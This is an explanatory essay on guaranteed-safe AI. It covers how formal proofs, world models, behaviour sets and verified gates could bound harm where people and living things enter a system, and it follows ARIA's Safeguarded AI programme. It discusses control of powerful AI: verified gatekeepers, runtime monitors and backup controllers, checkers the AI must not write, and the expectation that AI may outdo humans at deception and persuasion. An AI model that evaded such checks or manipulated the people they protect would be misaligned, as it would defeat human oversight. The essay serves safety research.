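# People and biology inside guaranteed-safe AI systems: what can be proved and what is only modelled

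## What a formal safety guarantee covers, and where people and living things enter

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety, such as a mathematical proof that the system will never cause a certain harm, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. The proof concerns a mathematical description of the world around the system. Engineers can describe a computer program that way almost completely, and a motor or a valve fairly well. People and other living things are much harder to describe, and nobody has a complete formal description of a driver, a patient or a wetland. Many of the systems for which a guarantee would matter include people or other living things, so a proof about such a system depends partly on models, measurements and assumptions.

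These proposals build on formal verification, an older method that uses logic to prove that a design meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Testing checks only a sample of those cases. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years. A proof can cover all of them at once, much as a school proof about triangles covers triangles that nobody has drawn. Finding the proof may take years of skilled work, but a computer can easily check it line by line. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that gave this family of proposals its name, puts the size of an adequate checker at a few hundred lines of code.

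### What verification has achieved for software

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes one well-documented demonstration, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. At the start, professional attackers called the Red Team had six weeks with the documents and source code of several vehicles, and they found serious weaknesses in every one. They connected to a small quadcopter while it was in the air, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

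The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the whole system was memory-safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks. They also proved that it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any proper message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The Red Team came back for another six weeks, again with full knowledge of the design, and could not break in.

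Real vehicles carry old software that nobody will ever verify, so in a harder test the researchers put an unverified camera application on the quadcopter's mission computer. They isolated it with seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). This time the Red Team started with administrator's rights inside the camera's partition. They destroyed the camera application in mid-flight but could not get out of the partition, and the quadcopter kept flying. Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, received similar software. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in the handling, and the Red Team again failed to get out of the partition.

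Proof on this scale took far more work than writing the code. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and a proof of about 480,000 lines. Design and coding took two person-years, the proof took eleven, and building the proof tools took another nine.

The results are impressive because the attackers knew everything about the design, but what the results leave out matters more here. The theorem about messages covers only those that reach the quadcopter, so a jammer can still cut the operator off. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions about the microkernel: that about 340 lines of assembly code (on one type of processor) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that nobody has tampered with the hardware and it stays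 within its operating conditions, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The developers add that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate them by other means.

When verified software fails, the fault tends to lie at such an edge. The programming-language researcher John Regehr and his team tested C compilers with random programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues recount that those bugs were in a front end that had not yet been verified and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the team found none of the mid-stage errors in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler.

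Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. In May 2026, Ammann published *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It cited HACMS as evidence of what was possible in principle and described a plan to have fleets of AI agents do the proving. The programme's first version, from early 2024, was intended to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on that is less likely, and has made cybersecurity the initial focus, with medical devices, transport and other physical systems to follow as the tools mature. But using more agents to prove theorems about a model of a patient does not make the model more accurate.

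### A proof is always about a model

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs may affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of unacceptable ones. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

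The definition sets a condition for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce something quantitative, such as a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or a guarantee that holds in the limit as computation grows. The world model should cover every potential future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximate those effects, which means erring on the side of allowing too much. The phrase "if feasible" matters for people and biology. Where nobody can over-approximate a person, a system can still meet the definition by using a best estimate of that person, and any error in the estimate carries over into the guarantee.

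In the formal definition, a policy π is the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model m is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if this number lies in a permitted range, such as a crash probability below one in a million. Since V takes only π and m as inputs, it can show at most how the policy behaves in the model, not in the world itself.

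The function returns a set of probability distributions rather than a single one so that it can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Uncertainty is Bayesian when a modeller can assign a probability to an outcome, and Knightian (after the economist Frank Knight) when the modeller can say only that the outcome is possible.

The final figure can also include uncertainty about the model. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that the system should then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is a thousand, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent. If ε is instead one in a thousand, the bound drops to about 37 per cent, even if the proof is flawless. No theorem gives the value of ε, so someone has to estimate it from evidence, which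 is much easier for a processor than for a crowd of people.

Dalrymple and colleagues think every strategy for safe AI shares this defect, because each relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. They argue that with a world model, those beliefs are at least written down where others can dispute them. That seems right, but writing the beliefs down doesn't show how often they will turn out to be true.

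### Wide enough to be true, narrow enough to be useful

A verifier is sound if it never passes a system that fails. If a sound verifier gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of a collision, the true chance in the model is no higher than that.

A model is sound in a related sense if it allows everything the real thing can do, and possibly more. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. For example, a model might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 13 metres per second, which is faster than any sprinter on record. A proof that a car will not hit the modelled pedestrian then also holds for real pedestrians on foot. The model may not cover someone riding an electric scooter downhill, who could exceed that speed.

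A nondeterministic model lists the possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, so a proof must hold for every one. It might include both the car ahead braking and the car not braking, whereas a probabilistic model would also give braking a probability, such as 2 per cent. A rare disaster adds only a little to the total risk in a probabilistic model, but in a nondeterministic model it makes the proof fail, however unlikely it is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism as a way to include people in a model that humans can still read.

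A guarantee can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but too weak to be useful. If a model allows a patient's blood glucose to change in any way after any dose of insulin, the verifier can prove only that the probability of harm is between 0 and 1, which is true of any probability.

These demands conflict. Each behaviour a modeller adds makes the model more likely to include what the real person will do, but it also makes the theorem weaker or harder to prove. Compromise is easier for a microkernel because a manual lists the processor's legal behaviours. For people, the range of things somebody might conceivably do is far wider than what people generally do. Much of the argument over guaranteed-safe AI is about how much of that range to include in the model, and what evidence would justify the choice.

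### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would bring if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no explicit model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: the model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and testers check whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
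- Level 3: the model is a probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over several, that human experts have fully audited. Machine learning may have helped to write it.
- Level 4: the model describes real phenomena and comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds.

Level 5 has little in common with Level 0. A requirement that a sorting program return its list in order concerns only inputs and outputs, so nothing about the world could make it false. Few requirements about harm are like this, because whether an output hurts someone depends on what happens after it leaves the machine.

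Engineers have built adequate models by hand for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars when they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-built models will be adequate for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and expect machine learning to supply the models instead. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

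Physics helps less with living things than Level 4 might suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans. The answer depends on facts about human cells that must be observed because nobody can deduce them from the laws of physics alone.

They propose mixing levels within one system, with strong models for the engineered parts and weaker ones for the social parts. A sensor might be modelled at Level 5, while the behaviour of a crowd cannot be. This is sensible and probably unavoidable, but a strong model of one part does not make up for a weak model of another. If the proof that a car will stop in time relies on a Level 2 model of passers-by, the conclusion cannot be above Level 2, even if the braking software is perfect.

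### Proved, modelled, measured, assumed

The levels are for grading models. For a whole system, it is more useful to ask which of roughly four kinds of support each part has.

A part of a system is proved when a theorem covers its own design, as with the C code of the seL4 kernel. If the theorem instead covers a description that stands in for the part, such as equations for how a body absorbs insulin, the part is modelled, and how well the description matches it has to be judged from evidence.

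A part is measured when data from trials support it, as with glucose sensors. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) put certain sensors in a class that must meet special controls. The text reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics (2022) sets a standard for low readings, those under 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). In the adult study, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on the share of these readings that fall within 15 mg/dL of the true value must exceed 85 per cent. A sensor can therefore meet this requirement even if more than one low reading in ten is off by over 15 mg/dL. An engineer who writes "sensor error never exceeds 15 mg/dL" into a proof is assuming more than the rule requires.

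Assumed parts are those the proof takes as given. Some assumptions are safe, such as the assumption in most proofs about software that the processor adds correctly. The assumption that a tired person will answer an alarm within ten seconds has the same logical status, but it is the kind that a reader of the certificate ought to see.

### Where people and biology come in

People enter these systems in several roles, and each role asks something different of the proof.

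An operator is a person whose action the system's safety depends on, such as a pilot answering an alert. Over-approximation is not enough to prove safety here, because a model that allows everything an operator might do also allows the operator to do nothing. The designer must either assume a response or give the system a way to stay safe without one. Ammann's thesis describes such a system, with a main controller, a runtime monitor that checks for trouble, a backup controller, and a certificate for the behaviour of all three together.

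A proof that involves a bystander, such as a pedestrian or the driver in the next lane, needs limits on what that person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues include models of humans and their preferences in their sketch of a verified self-driving car. They expect such models to be probabilistic, with some components written by experts and others learned from data.

A recipient is a person who reads, hears or otherwise takes in what the AI produces. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a robust version of this requirement would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. Recipients also raise a problem that bystanders mostly do not, because the AI chooses the words and those words may change what the recipient does next.

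The people who write and audit the specification need not appear in the world model. They choose ψ and decide whether m is good enough. If they leave something out, the proof will be valid but will not cover it. The seL4 developers warn that even a microkernel's users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. Ammann expects this role to become more demanding as AI takes over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions that humans still have to understand.

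Biology enters in fewer ways, as a body under treatment, a product or an ecosystem. The diagnostic agent that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine would need "a model of the human body", and building one would be an enormous task. Their example of a product is DNA from a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They count this among the easier near-term goals, and it is easier because the theorem is about a machine and a list of sequences. Biologists would still have to judge whether the list contains every sequence that could hurt someone. The ecosystem appears in their most ambitious example, an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate and must verifiably leave the ecosystem healthy.

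### One loop, part by part

An automated insulin pump, or artificial pancreas, has nearly all of this in a wearable device. In type 1 diabetes the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lets many cells take up glucose from the blood. The aim is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Prolonged high glucose damages the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves, and low glucose can cause unconsciousness or death much sooner.

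*Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, 2019) draws the device as a loop. A sensor under the skin measures the body's glucose level G(t) at time t and gives a reading Gₛ(t), which is G(t) plus a measurement error n(t). The control algorithm uses this reading to compute a commanded dose u꜀(t). The pump infuses insulin at a rate u(t), which depends on both the commanded dose and any external insulin b(t), and the body's response determines the next value of G(t). The patient is part of this loop, and FDA's *What is the pancreas?* likewise lists the patient as one of the system's four parts, along with the sensor, the algorithm and the pump.

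| Part of the loop | What the proof needs from it | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing code | The right command for every possible reading | Proved, if the maker does the work |
| Pump hardware | Delivery of the commanded dose | Assumed |
| Glucose sensor | A limit on the error n(t) | Measured |
| Body's response to insulin | A range for G(t) after each dose | Modelled |
| Meals and exercise | Limits on their size and timing | Assumed, or modelled as disturbances |
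| User's choices | Correct announcements and doses, and an answer to alarms | Assumed |

Only the first row resembles HACMS. The FDA classes the controller as a separate software device that takes readings from a compatible sensor and commands a compatible pump. Its boundary is therefore clear, and a theorem about it is a realistic goal. The theorem would not cover a fault in the pump's motor, just as the seL4 proof does not cover faulty hardware.

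The body's response to insulin is the hard part to guarantee. Infused insulin takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect once it is in the blood, and it stays in the system for three to five hours. Kushner and colleagues compare the device to a car with a sticky accelerator and no brakes, because the pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. The proof therefore has to cover the hours after every dose. During that time the body may not behave as the equations predict, since insulin sensitivity varies between people and changes within the same person with exercise, fever, stress, weight and growth. How tightly anyone can bound that variation is an empirical question.

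The device could handle meals and exercise more easily with advance warning, but when Kushner and colleagues wrote, no available sensor could accurately predict either. The controller received advance notice of a meal only if the user announced it. Users of conventional pumps miscount carbohydrates, forget the dose before a meal or fail to switch the pump off when they should, and they can make some of the same mistakes with a device that relies on announcements.

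A full guarantee for the loop would be conditional. If the pump delivers what the code commands, the sensor's error stays within a set limit, the body responds within a modelled range, and the user announces meals no larger than a certain size, then glucose stays above 70 mg/dL. The proof directly covers only the code. The other conditions are assumptions, and they are not independent, because most of them concern the same person. Someone whose glucose has fallen far below the modelled range may be losing consciousness and therefore unable to answer the alarm.

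## The view that people and organisms can be modelled as sets of possible behaviour

Nobody can prove that a patient will announce every meal or that an operator will answer every alarm. Many supporters of guaranteed-safe AI accept this but think a system can still be proved safe. The designer states the range of things the person might do, then proves that the system stays safe whatever the person does within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024. Nora Ammann, a co-author, has defended it against critics, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple and later Ammann directed, has funded work on the mathematics.

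### A set in place of a prediction

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate, so they use nondeterminism to keep it readable. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the safety specification against every behaviour in the set.

A behaviour in this sense can include chance. "Answers 95 alarms in 100" is one behaviour, "answers 90 in 100" is another, and a set might contain both and everything in between. If the system involves several people, the verifier has to account for every combination of their behaviours. Three people with four behaviours each give 64 combinations, and ten such people give about a million. A practical verifier would prove an upper limit on the harm from the worst combination, which would hold for all the others, instead of checking each one separately.

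The same method is meant for other highly complex systems, which would include living bodies. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by between 30 and 60 mg/dL, depending on exercise, illness and other factors (the figures are invented). Starting from 180, a dose of two units could leave the patient between 60 and 120. The bottom of that range is under the safe minimum of 70, so the verifier rejects the dose. One and a half units would leave glucose between 90 and 135, so the verifier accepts it. Neither decision requires predicting how the patient will respond that day. Ammann has suggested a similar kind of bound for viruses, based on whether their proteins could get them into human cells.

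Widening the range of possible responses in the model gives more protection against low glucose but makes prolonged high glucose more likely. If one unit of insulin might lower glucose by as much as 120, the largest dose that is safe in every case falls from about 1.8 units to about 0.9. A patient whose body responds weakly then gets half as much insulin and spends longer with high glucose.

### Accurate without being exact

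Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, in response to critics of guaranteed-safe AI who often object that nobody can model the world well enough to support a guarantee. If a model implies that some temperature will stay below 50, it is equally accurate whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49, though it is exact in neither case. Researchers in formal methods would call such a model sound but not complete, because not everything true follows from it. A safety guarantee needs a sound model, but that model can often be very incomplete.

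This answers one part of the objection fairly well. What a person does may depend on small things that nobody measures, such as how well they slept. A model would need all of that information to predict their exact actions, but not to set limits on what they could do. Those limits still have to be correct, and the distinction does not help to find them.

Ammann also argues that a model can often leave out most of the detail. One example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat meeting the ball, which the engineers represented with three extra springs. Ammann says this was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but acknowledges that the springs had no certified limit on their error. The example is therefore evidence that a crude model can be useful, but not that anyone can show such a model to be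 sound.

### Worst-case probability

An engineer may know from records that a valve sticks once in a thousand uses (Bayesian uncertainty) but have no idea how often a new operator will forget to open it (Knightian uncertainty). Dalrymple, in a first thesis for the ARIA programme from 2024, calls for one mathematical framework that can represent both. The candidates Dalrymple lists use sets of probability distributions.

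Call the set C. If the engineer knows every probability, C contains a single distribution. If the engineer knows only which outcomes are possible, C contains every distribution over those outcomes, including the ones that make a single outcome certain. Models of people will usually fall somewhere between. For instance, C might contain every distribution in which the operator answers an alarm with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. The verifier then looks for the worst case:

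P̄(harm) = the largest value of P(harm) for any distribution P in C

The system passes if P̄(harm) is below the limit in the specification. The bound holds as long as the operator's real response rate stays within the interval, even if it changes from day to day.

If a modeller treats all the unknown possibilities as equally likely and works with one distribution, the results depend on how the possibilities are described. Suppose all anyone knows is that an operator takes between one and ten seconds to respond. If every time in that range is equally likely, the chance of a response within five seconds is 44 per cent. If every speed is equally likely instead (from a tenth of a response per second to one), the chance is 89 per cent. Nothing in the evidence favours either description. Dalrymple's thesis notes that some spaces of possibilities have no natural way to spread probability evenly,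 and gives this as the reason a framework cannot leave out nondeterminism. If the modeller uses the set of all distributions over that range, the chance of a response within five seconds could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent until somebody collects data.

To find the worst case, the verifier needs to check only the extreme distributions in C, not the whole set. Adding a mixture of two distributions already in C doesn't change the worst case, because an average of two probabilities is never larger than the larger of the two. For a response rate between 0.90 and 0.99, the verifier needs to check only those two values.

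A harder problem is modelling what people know when they act. Suppose a car swerves left or right at random with even odds, and a pedestrian in front of it jumps left or right. If the pedestrian has to choose before the car swerves, the worst-case probability that the two end up on the same side is 50 per cent. If the pedestrian can see the car move first, the worst case is 100 per cent, even though the possible movements are the same, because the pedestrian could always jump the same way as the car. The order of the steps therefore matters in the mathematics, and participants at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether someone could devise a more convenient version in which it does not. A model of a person has to include what they can see or learn before acting, as well as their possible actions, and this becomes a serious difficulty if an AI could persuade the person.

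### Assumptions and guarantees

A single proof about a whole factory or hospital would be enormous, so engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning to break it into pieces. They write a contract for each component, under which the component will meet guarantee B if its surroundings meet assumption A. They then check that the guarantees of some components are strong enough to satisfy the assumptions of others, until they have a guarantee for the whole.

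Dalrymple's thesis gives a general form for the statements that such a proof would establish. Slightly simplified, it is:

for every θ in Θ, l(θ) ≤ P(B at time t₁, given A at time t₀) ≤ u(θ)

Here A might be "the alarm sounds while a trained operator is at the desk", and B "the operator has closed the valve". The times t₀ and t₁ might be one minute apart. The probability has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, for example 0.90 and 0.99. The symbol θ stands for the circumstances, such as the time of day or the number of other alarms sounding, and Θ is the range of circumstances the contract covers.

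The words "for every θ" make the contract much stronger than a statement about averages. Suppose an operator answers 97 per cent of alarms in normal conditions but only 70 per cent when several sound together, as happens with one alarm in ten. The contract is then false because it fails in the busy periods, even though the average is about 94 per cent. A modeller could let l depend on θ and set a lower limit for those periods, but the proof would then have to succeed with that lower figure.

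Engineers can prove that a software component meets its contract, but they can only collect evidence that a person will, so the operator's guarantee is an assumption in the larger proof. Some AI components pose a similar problem because nobody has written a formal specification for them. Dalrymple and colleagues point to techniques that automatically infer contracts between such components. These techniques find what the rest of the system requires of a component, so they could identify what an operator must do but could not ensure that the operator does it.

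### What counts as harm

A worst-case probability is of little use until somebody defines the harm. The first thesis offers this as an example of a specification:

E over ω∼Ω of ( ∃v∈V: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v) in WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

The terms are as follows:

- ω is one complete way in which all the unknowns could turn out, including the weather, equipment faults and what each person does. Ω is the probability distribution over these possibilities.
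- E is the average over Ω. The statement in the brackets is either true (1) or false (0), so its average is a probability.
- V is the set of people the specification protects, and ∃v means that there is at least one such person, v.
- S is a slot in the world model for whatever controls the system. S ↦ AIController puts the AI in that slot, and S ↦ DoNothing replaces it with a controller that takes no action.
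- Harmed(v) is true if person v comes to harm in the course of events that follows.
- ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- 10⁻⁴ is the limit, one in 10,000.

The formula means that there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed in the same circumstances if the AI had done nothing. It does not specify a time period, so users must decide whether the limit applies to a year, a journey or a course of treatment.

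The comparison with doing nothing means that an AI is not to blame for harm that would have happened anyway. It also makes the world model harder to build. The same ω appears twice, so the model must determine what would have happened to the same person on the same day without the AI. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the modeller needs an account of causes as well as statistics on how often people come to harm.

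Some consequences of the formula are debatable. An accident that injures a thousand people counts the same as one that injures a single person, because one injury is enough to satisfy the condition in brackets. Benefits don't count, so an AI that saved five people by actions that killed a sixth would fail in that scenario. Many people would accept this as a rule for machines, but it is a moral choice made by whoever writes the specification.

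The DoNothing baseline causes more problems in medicine. If an insulin pump does nothing, a patient with type 1 diabetes is seriously harmed by high glucose in nearly every scenario. If "harmed" covers any kind of harm, the statement in the brackets is therefore almost never true, and the pump meets the specification however badly it doses. A designer could fix this vacuous specification by comparing the pump with ordinary treatment or by counting low glucose as a separate harm. Neither fix is difficult, but someone has to notice that one is needed, because the proof checker won't detect the problem.

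A later revision of the thesis brings the specification closer to behaviour sets. It adds a search for the worst way the nondeterministic unknowns could turn out, so the average applies only to unknowns that have probabilities. It also refers to work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others on measuring harm. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 keeps the comparison with doing nothing as an example specification, without a numerical limit.

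### The operator and the interlock

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical process, with a 0.01 probability each year that its actions cause a dangerous rise in pressure. The pressure would not rise if the AI did nothing, so any resulting injury counts under the specification. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.

Engineers have proved that the alarm will sound. The operator then responds in time with a probability r, which the model puts between 0.90 and 0.99. If the operator does not respond, an interlock (a device that shuts the process down by itself) works with a probability k of at least 0.95. Someone gets hurt only if the hazard arises, the operator fails and the interlock also fails:

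P(harm) = 0.01 × (1 − r) × (1 − k)

The worst case has the lowest permitted values of r and k, which gives 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000. This is half the limit, so the system passes. In a year, 10,000 such plants would have about 100 hazards. On average, operators would miss at most ten of these, and the interlocks would fail in at most 5% of the missed cases, giving at most one accident every two years.

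| Operator's response rate | Harm per year if the interlock works 95% of the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled as 0.90 to 0.99 | At most 5 in 100,000 | Proof succeeds |
| Modelled as anything from 0 to 1 | At most 5 in 10,000 | Proof fails |
| Really 0.70, but modelled as 0.90 to 0.99 | 1.5 in 10,000 | Proof succeeds, and the real system exceeds the limit |

An unconstrained operator may ignore every alarm, so the worst case depends on the interlock alone, which isn't good enough. The proof therefore has to assume something about the operator, in this case that they respond at least 90 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 70 per cent, the theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this plant.

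I think the best practical argument for behaviour sets is that the calculation also shows a designer where to spend money. With the interlock at 0.95, any response rate above 0.80 keeps harm below the limit, so the engineers could have assumed less about the operator and still had their proof. If they improved the interlock to better than 0.99, the plant would meet the limit even if the operator never responded, and the proof would need no claim about the operator.

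The person's range of possible behaviour is written on one line of the model, where a regulator or the operators themselves can dispute it, and anyone can work out how much of the safety case depends on it.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent. The example assumes that the interlock works 95 per cent of the time when the operator has already failed. Suppose the engineers instead measured 95 per cent over all hazards. The interlock would then fail in five of every 100 hazards. If one power cut can disable the interlock and keep the operator from seeing the hazard, all five failures could be among the ten hazards that the operator missed. The rate of harm would then be 5 in 10,000, the same as with no operator.

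A true rate of 0.70 would be easy to detect across 10,000 plants, where operators would miss about 30 alarms a year instead of ten or fewer. A single plant would have a real alarm only about once a century, so its managers would have to rely on drills or on records from other plants, and hope that their own operators would respond the same way to a real alarm.

### Where the method fits

A model that allows every possible movement of a pedestrian is useful for the next two seconds but nearly useless for the next minute, because someone who can run at 13 metres per second stays within 26 metres over two seconds but might be 780 metres away after a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying an AI system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode unless it passes again. The first thesis describes a version in which the verifier checks before each action that a backup controller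 could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. This suits a car, which can usually stop, better than an insulin pump, because a dose of insulin goes on working for hours and no backup can remove it.

Large numbers of people help too. If a million households each independently switch on a kettle in a given minute with probability 0.1, the total will almost always be within 1,500 of 100,000. For a single household, the only safe statement is that the kettle may be on or off. Ammann accepts that guaranteed-safe AI is less suited to problems that depend on individual actions that do not average out in this way. The estimate for the total can also fail if households act together, as when many people switch on their kettles at half-time in a football final. The limits then have to come from records of such evenings.

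Ammann also does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Ammann sees electricity grids, supply chains and the management of research as better candidates, because the science is solid and small disturbances do not grow out of control. Dalrymple's thesis set similar conditions for early demonstrations: the field should have a broad scientific consensus, the relevant quantities should be measurable, and the outcome should not be too sensitive to its starting point. Dalrymple also warned that in subjects such as crime, even a fully transparent model can encode bias in its parameters and structure in ways that are hard to notice.

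These concessions exclude many cases. By Ammann's standard, a clinical trial with thousands of patients fits the method better than an insulin pump, which depends on what one patient eats and remembers to report. The operator in the chemical plant is a borderline case, because a single response to an alarm does not average out, but the response rate of many trained operators over many alarms might.

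Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious argument that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans in the real world. This would be possible only if the world, including its people, were predictable enough, and in that case it should be possible to build an accurate world model for safety as well. The argument has some force against anyone who thinks both that AI could outmanoeuvre humanity and that nobody can model human behaviour. But an AI with a plan needs only one route that works and can correct its course on the way, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The AI's own model may also be unreadable, and readability was the reason for using behaviour sets.

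### How ARIA's programme changed

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was supposed to test these ideas on real systems. In 2024 Dalrymple planned work on mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Possible early demonstrations included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks, and the longer list also included medical devices, epidemics and robots that work around people.

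ARIA cut the machine-learning part of the programme first. It had set aside £18 million for one organisation to train AI systems for the programme's methods. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the money was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants, and ARIA stopped the selection. It moved the money to the mathematical tools, which it wanted to extend to software, hardware and systems of several AI agents.

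ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment or operations, and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA explains on its programme page that AI had advanced faster than it projected, which had "falsified" the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civil and harmful uses might not become openly available. It judged that the need for guaranteed tools was greatest and most urgent in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had also argued in the interview that the programme had to have an effect sooner because there was less time before AI changes society, and that results come back much faster in information technology.

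Existing projects could run to their planned end. One of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, included interviews with more than 80 people in the industry and produced mathematical models of how the chains work. The theoretical work also continued. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, some now closed, that share the aim of developing a language in which modellers can represent different kinds of uncertainty and soundly over-approximate many fields.

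Ammann's 2026 thesis still includes people and biology among the possible applications. It lists medical-device controllers, clinical trials, robots in human environments, and the monitoring and tuning of bioreactors, the vessels in which manufacturers grow cells or microbes. For scientific models of epidemics or ecosystems, however, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness, which would show that a model doesn't contradict itself but not that it describes the epidemic or ecosystem accurately.

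The call for cybersecurity proposals is dated 20 May 2026, and ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects' subjects include containing AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann left open whether there would be another call before then.

ARIA did not list a failure to model people among its reasons for the change, but the change means that the programme's main tests will take place where a behaviour set for a person is easiest to write. The person in a cybersecurity proof is usually an attacker, and the model can let the attacker send any message, as the proofs about the HACMS quadcopter did. Such a model is sound for messages without any study of attackers, and the theorem can still be strong because the software doesn't rely on attackers to do anything. But if a proof relies on an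 operator to close a valve, it fails when the model lets the operator do anything, including leave the valve open.

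## The view that the proof should stop at a gate in front of people and biology

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, the founder of Beneficial AI Research, want to handle people and biology much as a cybersecurity proof handles an attacker. Engineers would put a gate in front of each machine that an AI could use to do serious harm. A gate is a verified checkpoint that lets an AI's output through only if it passes a formal check. Engineers would then prove that the machine does only what the gate allows, without trying to model the crowd, the patient or the virus.

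Stopping the proof at the gate limits the theorem to things that engineers have built. Somebody still has to decide what the gate should let through, and for a machine that makes DNA, that decision depends on biology.

### How a gate works

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect AI systems to overtake the best humans at hacking, deception and persuasion. But even the most capable system cannot prove a false theorem, so a machine could act on an AI's proposals without trusting the AI, as long as each proposal came with a proof. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the right key, a plane that refuses to fly into buildings and a processor that runs only certified programs. Each would work in roughly the same way:

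1. People write a rule in a formal language, and engineers build it into the machine's controller.
2. The AI proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action obeys the rule.
3. A small program checks the proof line by line.
4. If the proof is correct, the hardware carries out the action. If the proof is missing or contains an error, nothing happens.

Nobody has to understand the proof itself. People do have to understand the rule and trust the checker, which the AI must not write.

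If the rule is simple, the AI has to prove almost nothing. Suppose a DNA synthesiser may make only sequences that carry a biosafety board's digital signature. The machine can check the signature itself. The harder proof is about the machine. Engineers would have to prove, only once for each design, that no input can make the hardware run without a valid signature. The HACMS researchers proved something similar about their quadcopter, which dropped every message that lacked the right credentials.

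Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, describes the aim as making harm impossible under the laws of physics, which is a much stronger sense of "provable" than persuading a judge. A gate for DNA would need both kinds of proof. Let P be the set of sequences the gate permits, and H the set of harmful ones. The safety argument then has two steps:

the machine makes x ⇒ x is in P

x is in P ⇒ x is not in H

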